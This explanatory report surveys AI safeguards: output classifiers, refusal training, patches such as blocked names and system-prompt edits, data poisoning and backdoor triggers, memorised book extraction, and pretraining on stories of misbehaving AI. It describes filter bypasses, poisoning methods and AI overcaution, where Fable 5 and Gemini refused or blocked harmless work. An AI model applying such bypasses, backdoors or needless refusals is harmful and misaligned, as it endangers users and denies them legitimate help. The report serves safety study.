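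OpenAI has combined automated and human review. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI flags conversations about biology and then analyses whether the responses are dangerous. Human experts also watch for violations, and the company can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police.

Telling users about a filter helps people get around it, but hiding it makes the product hard to trust. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted some requests about developing language models without telling users, who had no way to tell a deliberately limited answer from a bad one. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the hidden restrictions within two days and later admitted that hiding them was a mistake.

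Even visible filters can make a model hard to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused to answer some of their questions or passed them to a less capable model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened every time. When the less capable model answers some of the questions, the score partly measures that model instead of Fable 5.

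### Testing a filter on invented conversations

Developers need labelled conversations to measure a filter's errors, but real conversations about weapons are scarce and sensitive. Anthropic faced this problem when it built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations.

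After a year of testing Claude in a secure environment, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish work on a weapon from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and generated hundreds of test prompts. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to improve the classifier.

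Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, which made 96.2% of its labels correct. These figures reveal something about the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so

share of prompts that were harmful = 3.8% / 5.2% = about 73%

Nearly three-quarters of the test was about weapons, but such conversations are rare in real use. A few hundred prompts are also too few to show that false alarms are rare enough. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, a classifier with a false positive rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. On 10 million harmless conversations, that rate would produce 300,000 false alarms.

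The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

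Missed conversations are much harder to find, because nobody normally reviews the ones a filter has passed. In the example of 10 million responses, the single filter missed 50, scattered among more than 9.9 million others. A reviewer reading at random would have to read about 200,000 responses to find each one. Developers therefore estimate recall mostly from invented attacks, and they can't be sure that real attackers behave the same way.

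### What refusal training leaves in the model

Refusal training and output filters are different safeguards, although a user may see much the same message from both. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it writes a refusal. An output filter leaves the model unchanged, so the model may begin to write a dangerous answer, but the filter stops the user from receiving the rest.

Refusal training and classifiers can each stop attacks that the other misses. In Anthropic's tests with artificially generated attacks, Claude's training alone stopped 14% of them. Adding the first practical version of the classifiers raised that to more than 95%, so the classifiers stopped about 19 of every 20 attacks that had got past the training. The attacks were written to defeat refusal training, so the 14% is a poor guide to how often Claude refuses a plain request.

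In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning does to abilities a model already has. They mostly used small artificial models, where they could tell exactly which abilities were present. In one experiment, a model that could count how often one letter appeared in a string learned to count another letter. In many of the new training examples, the two counts differed by a fixed amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the original letter and adding that amount.

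The researchers call such an addition a wrapper. If f is the original ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes

output = g(f(input))

The model's output suggested that it had lost the original ability, but when Jain and colleagues removed a few weights or neurons, it often went back to its original behaviour. Fine-tuning it on a little of the original data also restored the ability within a few steps. They found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

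Counting letters is very different from refusing to discuss weapons, and the experiments do not prove that every refusal works like a wrapper. Maini and colleagues later ran more realistic tests. They trained a language model to refuse harmful requests and found that further training on school mathematics undid much of this. Mathematics problems could hardly have taught the model how to carry out those requests, so it must have kept the ability to answer them. Jain and colleagues had warned that developers might accidentally remove a safeguard in this way.

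Someone who downloads an open-weight model has to train away its refusals, but has no separate filter to remove, because the filter is another program that runs on the developer's computers and doesn't come with the weights. A probe can also be left out, even though it reads the model's internal activity, because whoever runs the model decides whether to apply it. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and a company building a product for the public may well use it, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave it out.

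### Updating filters and fitting them to users

Determined users have got past filters like these, and theoretical results show limits on what a filter weaker than the model it guards can detect. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It therefore uses several safeguards together, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them, and fixes weaknesses as people report them.

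A developer can fix an output filter quickly. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its filter should have blocked. The US government then restricted exports of the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. In under three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. A company that had relied on filtering the training data would have had to train the model again, and the knowledge it would have needed to remove is much the same as what programmers need to fix their own software.

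Developers can also apply different filters to different users of the same model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
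| Benign | Fixing a known fault in a program | Allow |

Security professionals do the work in the second group every day, with permission from the system's owner. A criminal might make the same request, and no classifier can tell the professional from the criminal by the words alone. Anthropic blocks such requests in Fable 5 but offers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of approved organisations.

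A broad output filter can limit legitimate users as much as missing training data would. Wei objected to filtering biology from the training data because it would make Claude less useful to scientists, yet for the first two months Fable 5's output filter kept nearly all biology from them anyway. Anthropic could reverse much of this without changing the model, unlike a gap in the training data. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier over several weeks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Anthropic still did not consider Fable 5 suitable for professional biology research.

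## Fixing single failures with patches

Retraining an output filter can take weeks, as it did for Fable 5. When a single embarrassing failure is reported in the news, the developer usually wants to stop it the same day and can often do so with a patch.

Patches take several forms. The times in the table are rough and leave out most testing.

| Patch | What the developer changes | Time needed | What stays the same |
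|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked word or name | A list in the software around the model | Minutes to hours | The model, and its answers to other wordings |
| Removed label | The labels an app may display | Minutes to hours | What the model confuses with what |
| Changed system prompt | The standing instructions the model receives | Minutes to hours | The weights, so the model may ignore the instruction |
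| Rewritten request | Software that alters a user's words before the model reads them | Hours to days | The weights, and requests the rule did not foresee |
| Added training examples | Some of the weights | Days to weeks | Most of what the model learned in pretraining |

Adding training examples is the only patch that changes the model itself. Developers can reverse the other patches as quickly as they make them, but a mistake in one reaches every user just as quickly.

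### Google Photos and gorillas

Google launched its Photos app in May 2015 with software that labelled what was in people's pictures. A couple of months later, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, promised to fix the problem and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. By 2018 Google was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures.

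The block was still in place eight years later. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) tested the app on a collection of 44 images. The app found the cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

Two former employees blamed the original mistake on training data with too few photos of Black people. Google says it has since made its image collections more diverse. But years after the first incident, the company's Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing.

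The patch did stop the original insult, because an app that cannot display the word "gorilla" cannot call anyone a gorilla, however unusual the photo. But it also stops people from searching for their zoo pictures of gorillas, and it keeps outsiders from finding out whether the software still confuses people with gorillas. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a newer image search tool, it returned pictures of other gorillas without naming the animal. This suggests that Google's software can recognise gorillas, but not that it would never mistake a person for one.

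### Names that stopped ChatGPT

In November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names caused no errors for customers who used OpenAI's models through its API, so the block was in the software around ChatGPT and not in the model.

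The patch for Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed other people's misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor. Turley said that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

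The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismisses much of the published explanation as speculation. Zittrain, who also teaches law, said he had not asked for a block. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and lifted that block in early December.

Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Attackers can also exploit blocks. Riley Goodside, who writes and tests prompts at Scale AI, put the name in faint type inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website owner might similarly hide a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it. In The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), Turley called it chilling for academics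 to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased".

A block also leaves the false claim in the model. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes a complaint that the privacy group filed for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block prompts containing the person's name, but this would block all information about the person. noyb argues that this breaks European data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate, not just hide errors.

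A broader change later dealt with a worse case. ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, murdered two of his children. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the story stopped appearing after OpenAI had ChatGPT search the web when someone asked who a person was. That change can help many people whom OpenAI has never put on a list, although the model may still contain whatever led it to invent the story.

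### Gemini's pictures of people

A fix for one failure can cause another. Image generators have tended to draw people of a single type. OpenAI's test model, for example, drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". Google tried to make its Gemini app show a range of people when someone asked for football players, for instance. By February 2024, the app was producing historically inaccurate pictures because it showed a range of people even where that made no sense.

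Google's explanation, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), was that its tuning had not accounted for requests that clearly should not show a range of people, such as those set in a particular historical context. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. About three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped it from producing any pictures of people while it worked on a better version.

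Raghavan, a senior vice president, does not say whether "tuning" meant extra training or instructions added to users' requests. Either would fail in this way if it treated "a football player" and "a medieval king" alike.

### Grok's changing instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes the system prompt for its chatbot Grok, so outsiders can follow its patches line by line. In February 2025 users found a line telling Grok to ignore any source that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and that a senior engineer there blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI.

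In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Soon afterwards, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, as Czopek (2025) describes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and some of its posts praised Hitler. xAI paused the replies and blamed a change it had made to Grok's code on the night of 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder reports that the change had restored an old instruction that led Grok to copy the tone of other people's posts. xAI removed that instruction.

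Within days, a new version of Grok had a related problem. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the incident and answered "Hitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. Willison (2025), a programmer who tracked the changes, notes that xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the original instruction had not always worked.

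Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. This is weak evidence that the training data was at fault, because he was promoting xAI's next model at the time and xAI itself blamed the instructions. Both explanations could be right, since the instructions may have brought out rhetoric that Grok had learned in pretraining.

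### Liver tests under another name

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that some of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, gave misleading health advice. One summary listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Seriously ill people might have read it and skipped a follow-up appointment.

Google removed the summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests. But a search for "lft reference range", which uses the common abbreviation, still returned one, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’*. Google said it was reviewing the new examples and that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information accurate.

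Soon afterwards, the reworded searches also stopped producing summaries, according to Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries*. Journalists had already published those wordings by then, but a patient could phrase the question in many other ways or ask about a different topic, such as kidneys.

### How many failures there are to fix

Patching works best when a product has few distinct failures. Suppose that the second most common failure happens half as often as the most common one, the third happens a third as often, and so on. This is a long-tailed distribution, with a few common failures and many rare ones. If there are N failures in total and the developer completely fixes the m most common, then

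share of bad responses removed = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

The table compares an invented product that has 20 distinct failures with one that has 100,000.

| Failures patched | Bad responses left, 20 failures | Bad responses left, 100,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 76% |
| 20 | 0% | 70% |
| 100 | – | 57% |
| 1,000 | – | 38% |
| 10,000 | – | 19% |

Twenty patches completely fix the first product but leave 70% of the bad responses in the second. For the second product, each tenfold increase in patches removes only another 19% of the original bad responses.

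The rare failures are also hard to find. If the second product gives a million bad responses a month, the most common failure accounts for about 83,000 of them and the thousandth most common for about 83. The rarest failure, which may be the most harmful, happens less than once a month, and the user who sees it may not report it.

Patches work less well when people reword their requests. If each patch catches only half the ways of asking for the same thing, 1,000 patches leave 69% of the bad responses instead of 38%. Attackers look for the wordings that a patch misses, and ordinary users can find them by accident. In Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user reports that the app refused to search for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" but found the pictures under "hemp".

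The side effects of patches add up too. If each patch wrongly blocks one in 100,000 harmless requests, and no two block the same requests, 1,000 patches block 1% of harmless requests.

A patch is therefore adequate when the developer can list the exact cases, the list is short and rarely changes, and users lose little of value. Google's removed labels come close to meeting all three conditions, because the app can only use labels that Google allows. ChatGPT's blocked names meet the first two conditions better than the third. The liver searches don't meet the first, because people can ask the same question in many ways. To fix failures like these, a developer needs a classifier that recognises the subject, or a change to the model.

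### The case for patching first

A patch can stop a known harm while the developer works on a better fix. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the gorilla incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She told The New York Times that people rarely need to label a gorilla, so the benefit was small compared with the harm of repeating a racist stereotype. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, welcomed the removal of the liver summaries but warned that other wordings could still produce them.

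Retraining can also take too long to help a model that is about to launch. OpenAI faced this problem with a much less serious failure. Beginning with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause, so it added a line forbidding these mentions to the system prompt of Codex, its coding tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the line also forbade mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

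But once a temporary patch works, there is much less pressure to do anything more, because users stop complaining and journalists move on. The block in Google Photos was still in place after eight years, when the reporters tested it, though Google may have decided that a permanent block was the better choice.

### Checking whether the cause is gone

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company looked for a cause of ChatGPT's goblin mentions. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

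During training, OpenAI rewarded the model for answers in the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the researchers checked, answers with creature words scored higher than answers to the same task without them. The creature words also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples in later training.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. But mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which had never offered the personality to users. Retiring the personality had stopped its most visible effects without changing what the next model learned. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training examples containing the creature words. These changes should affect later models.

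The most direct way to test such a repair is to switch the patch off. Anyone can try this with Codex, because OpenAI published a command that runs it without the line about goblins. If a later model run without the line still doesn't bring up goblins, the patch is no longer the reason. Even then, the training filter might have removed the particular words but left the tendency to use whimsical metaphors. Testers should therefore look for new recurring words that were never on the list, and for the same tendency in other products.

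OpenAI's account gives good evidence about the cause but no results from a model trained after the repair. To find out which change worked, OpenAI could train otherwise identical models, one with only the reward removed, one with only the examples filtered, and one with both changes.

Such tests are much more convincing for a common failure than for a rare one. If n independent tests find no failures, the true rate is probably below

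3 / n

with about 95% confidence. Three hundred clean answers would put the rate below 1%, which is useful for a verbal habit. Mitchell, however, was worried about mistakes that might affect one user in a billion. Google would need about three billion photos without an error to show that its app had reached that standard. It could have fixed the original confusion years ago and still have no practical way to prove it.

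## Harms from training data that output filters catch poorly

Patches and output filters work only on responses that a person or a program can recognise as bad, but some harms from training text produce responses that look ordinary. A model may repeat a false claim that a stranger planted on the web, recite a page of someone's novel, or favour a certain kind of choice across thousands of answers that each seem reasonable. To notice these harms, a developer has to know what was in the training data or look at many answers together, and a filter that checks one answer at a time does neither.

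### Planting text where crawlers will find it

Anyone can open a website, edit a wiki or comment on someone else's page, and a crawler collects the result along with everything else. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone does this to change how a future model behaves. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired web domains that the datasets still pointed to.

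An attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison because they are trained on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data.

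Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

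The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

The pretraining experiments tested one narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it before any post-training. Gibberish is also one of the easiest failures for an output filter to recognise. The experiments do not show that 250 documents could make a finished chatbot lie about an election. In another experiment, the team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, but further training on clean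 text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Poisoned fine-tuning data can create a backdoor, so that a model that normally refuses harmful requests complies when the prompt contains a trigger. An output filter has a fair chance of catching the harmful answer, because it checks the answer regardless of why the model wrote it. Testing the model before release is less likely to reveal the backdoor, since a tester who does not know the trigger sees normal refusals.

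### What the cleaning steps let through

Planted text has no effect if the developer's cleaning removes it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on a random web page would survive. They posted nothing on real websites, and instead replaced existing comments in saved Common Crawl pages. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

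chance of inclusion = chance the page has comments × chance the extractor keeps the comment × chance the page passes the filters

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = about 0.13%

At that rate, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, though they acknowledge that some websites may block such comments in ways that a saved page does not reveal. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus whose filters Graf and colleagues used. But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so they would make up a much smaller share of the text than of the documents.

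The filters removed most of these pages, but for reasons unrelated to the planted text. They removed about the same share of pages that had their original comments.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they studied tools that opponents of AI already use against crawlers. One, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers code and prose with deliberate errors. The code might swap two branches of a program, and one sports report described a game played by the nonexistent "Fort Worth Astros". Reviewers found at least one defect in 66.5% of a sample of the code. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the cleaning process developed for StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

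Less of the prose passed the filters, and the share varied widely by pipeline. About 51% passed C4's rules, 13% passed those of FineWeb, another widely used web dataset, and 0.1% passed DCLM-Baseline's. None of the filters removed text for being wrong. Most of the rejected prose failed because it looked like technical documentation, and the rule responsible rejected genuine documentation even more often.

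Some of this material has already reached training data. Zhang and colleagues verified 564 distinct documents from three such tools in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and most of the others were nonsense pages meant to waste a crawler's time. They also searched the parts of FineWeb built from two earlier crawls and found one nonsense page. They did not train a model on any of this text, so its effect is unknown.

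### Propaganda written for machines

Governments may have more to gain from changing what a model says about the world than from making it produce gibberish. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda, now usually called the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, cites later investigations that counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and concluded that the articles were apparently meant mainly to flood training data. It also cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses.

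The audit is weak evidence about training data, because a chatbot that searches the web may find a propaganda article while answering, even if the developer removed that article from the training data.

A controlled experiment by Graf and colleagues gives reasons to doubt that planted opinions last. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They gave the models new pairs of answers that differed only in which rival they favoured, and checked which answer each model assigned a higher probability. The table shows how often that answer favoured the planted side when one training token in 1,000 came from the planted passages.

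| Parameters | Clean model | Poisoned model | Clean, after instruction tuning | Poisoned, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The planted passages changed all the pretrained models by similar amounts. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example conversations, then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In the largest model, it reduced a shift of 19 percentage points to less than three. No measurable effect remained when the planted passages did not look like a dialogue or a list of questions and answers.

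At the lowest dose, one planted token in 100,000, the shift before instruction tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. This fits Souly's finding about absolute numbers, because the largest model trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest. The same percentage therefore gave it about 520,000 planted tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smallest.

The Pravda network could supply a dose in this range. If its articles averaged 500 tokens, 3.6 million of them would total 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.01% of an 18-trillion-token corpus like Marin's. Filters would remove many of the articles, though, and the rest would cover many subjects in many languages. On the other hand, training data includes a great deal about Boeing and Airbus from other sources. The experiment did not test a false story about something obscure, such as a small village, where that story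 might be the only text on the subject.

An output filter can do little about this kind of harm. "Pilots prefer flying Boeing" is an ordinary sentence, and a filter would have to detect both that it is unsupported and that the model makes such claims too often. Developers have better options before training. TildeOpen's developers removed websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, and screened Russian-language text by topic. However, filtering by web address works only on known sites and misses copies of their articles elsewhere.

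Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find recent additions. These methods would also remove some useful discussion. Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite the corpus, which worked less well against propaganda than against gibberish. Rewriting removed the planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted opinions.

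Even a filter with imperfect recall makes an attack harder. If an attack needs 250 documents to pass the filter, and the filter catches a fraction R of the attacker's documents, the attacker must get 250 / (1 − R) documents into the data being filtered. That is 2,500 documents at 90% recall and 25,000 at 99%.

### Text the model has memorised

A model can learn text it should not repeat even if no one planted that text in its training data. Training makes the model a little more likely to produce each passage, and a model trained on a passage often enough can reproduce it word for word. Researchers showed in 2021 that GPT-2 could output people's personal details from its training data. A common test is to give a model 50 tokens from a known training document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

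Removing duplicates reduces memorisation because training adjusts the model towards a page's wording once instead of hundreds of times. But a model can still memorise a passage that appears only once, and near-copies can escape a search for duplicates. A famous novel probably also survives in quotations, study guides and pirated editions with different formatting. Other training methods can guarantee that no single example has much influence, but they produce worse models. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues reported in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) that no leading large model used these methods at the time.

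Developers also tried to stop memorised text at the output. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. To test the idea at its strongest, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stops a model from ever completing a listed sequence:

1. Before release, a program lists every run of ten tokens that appears repeatedly in the training data.
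2. Each time the model is about to write a token, the software checks whether that token would complete a run on the list.
3. If it would, the software sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

They stored the list in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed run but occasionally flags an unlisted one. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, a list of runs that occurred more than once took 1.6 gigabytes.

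The exact-match filter made the models' output less similar to the training text, but near-copies still got through. A model could copy nine tokens, change the tenth and then continue copying. Even when nobody was trying to defeat Copilot's filter, Copilot changed capital letters, spacing or spelling enough to avoid an exact match. It also reproduced a well-known piece of code with French variable names when the prompt used French names. In tests on models without the filter, researchers found up to twice as much memorised text when they counted near-copies as well as exact ones. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their similarity measure can flag text that wasn't copied and miss text that was, so a filter that used it would block some original writing.

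A near-copy of training text can be as harmful as an exact copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that copyright infringement does not require identical text, because the legal test is substantial similarity. Someone's home address is just as revealing with different punctuation.

### Whole books from deployed models

Larger models have since memorised far longer passages. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites tests of 17 open-weight models on 50 books, which found that some models had memorised entire books almost word for word. Companies can add safeguards to models they run themselves, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four deployed models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more.

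Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request and, in single runs, produced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only long, nearly identical passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the same request. After the researchers got past the refusals, Claude produced 95.8% of the book, and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% before refusing to continue. Most of the team's experiments with 11 copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. The researchers had chosen many of those books because an earlier model had memorised them.

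*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) cautions that a model may reproduce a training passage exactly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. It proposes comparing the probability the model assigns to the passage with those it assigns to similar passages it never trained on. This caution matters for a stock phrase or a standard licence, but predictability could hardly explain why a model reproduces three-quarters of a novel.

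A filter could compare answers with a library of copyrighted books and catch near matches as well as exact ones. The developer would need a copy of every work and would have to decide how much quotation to allow in a book review. Personal data is harder to filter because an address copied from a private page looks the same as a shop's address, and blocking all addresses would stop the model from helping people find the shop.

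Copyright law may also make output filtering insufficient. Ahmed and colleagues describe two US judgments that found training can be fair use, within limits. In both cases, the writers who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court found that the memorised copy inside a model can infringe copyright, as can the copy in its output. That ruling was under appeal when the study appeared. If that view prevails, even a perfect output filter would leave an unlawful copy in the weights, and the developer would have to keep the work out of the training data or prevent the model from memorising it.

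### The dispute over paywalled articles

It is difficult to keep a work out of training data when it is already in the archive that most developers use. In November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner into that archive, Common Crawl. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, Reisner found millions of paywalled articles in the archive and reported that companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had used it for training. The Atlantic also said that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers about its activities.

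Common Crawl's executive director denied both charges the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), writing that the crawler collects only publicly accessible pages, never logs in and obeys websites' instructions not to crawl them. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as going behind a paywall. Common Crawl saves the code that a server sends without running the scripts in it. If a newspaper sends the whole article and relies on a script to hide it from people who have not paid, the crawler receives the whole article without logging in.

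According to Skrenta, when a publisher asks for articles to be removed, Common Crawl leaves them out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. It does not delete them from the files it has already published, because editing those files would damage the integrity of the archive. A developer who downloads the older files therefore still gets the articles, even if a search no longer finds them.

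Digital Applied (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 the trade body DCN sent Common Crawl a legal demand on behalf of six news organisations, including the Associated Press and The New York Times. DCN asked Common Crawl to stop collecting protected articles and remove those already in its datasets. A developer can already drop a publisher's web addresses from its own copy of the datasets, but this would miss articles reposted on other websites.

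### How training text portrays AI

Pretraining may also teach a model how to behave. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, as well as research papers warning about both. When a developer later tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on this material to predict what an AI assistant does.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and varying what the text said about AI. For one model, they removed about 9% of the documents using a blocklist meant to catch text about AI. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents, such as news articles and film summaries, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the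 text when they were added throughout training.

Each question used to measure the models' tendencies offered two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, the one that went against what their developers would want. When tested after post-training, the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

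| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Badly behaved AI added only at the end | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The researchers had written the artificial documents around these same questions, which could have inflated the result. But on 1,503 other questions, for which they wrote no documents, the good examples still reduced the rate before post-training from 40% to 6%.

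One way to measure how much of an effect survived is to divide the difference from the ordinary model after post-training by the difference before it. For the good examples, this gives

(33.5 − 9.3) / (44.7 − 9.2) = 24.2 / 35.5 = 68%

The same calculation gives 42% for removing text about AI and 32% for adding bad examples at the end of training. Adding bad examples throughout training, however, left the model better behaved after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a lot about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, as Li's team found with text from 4chan.

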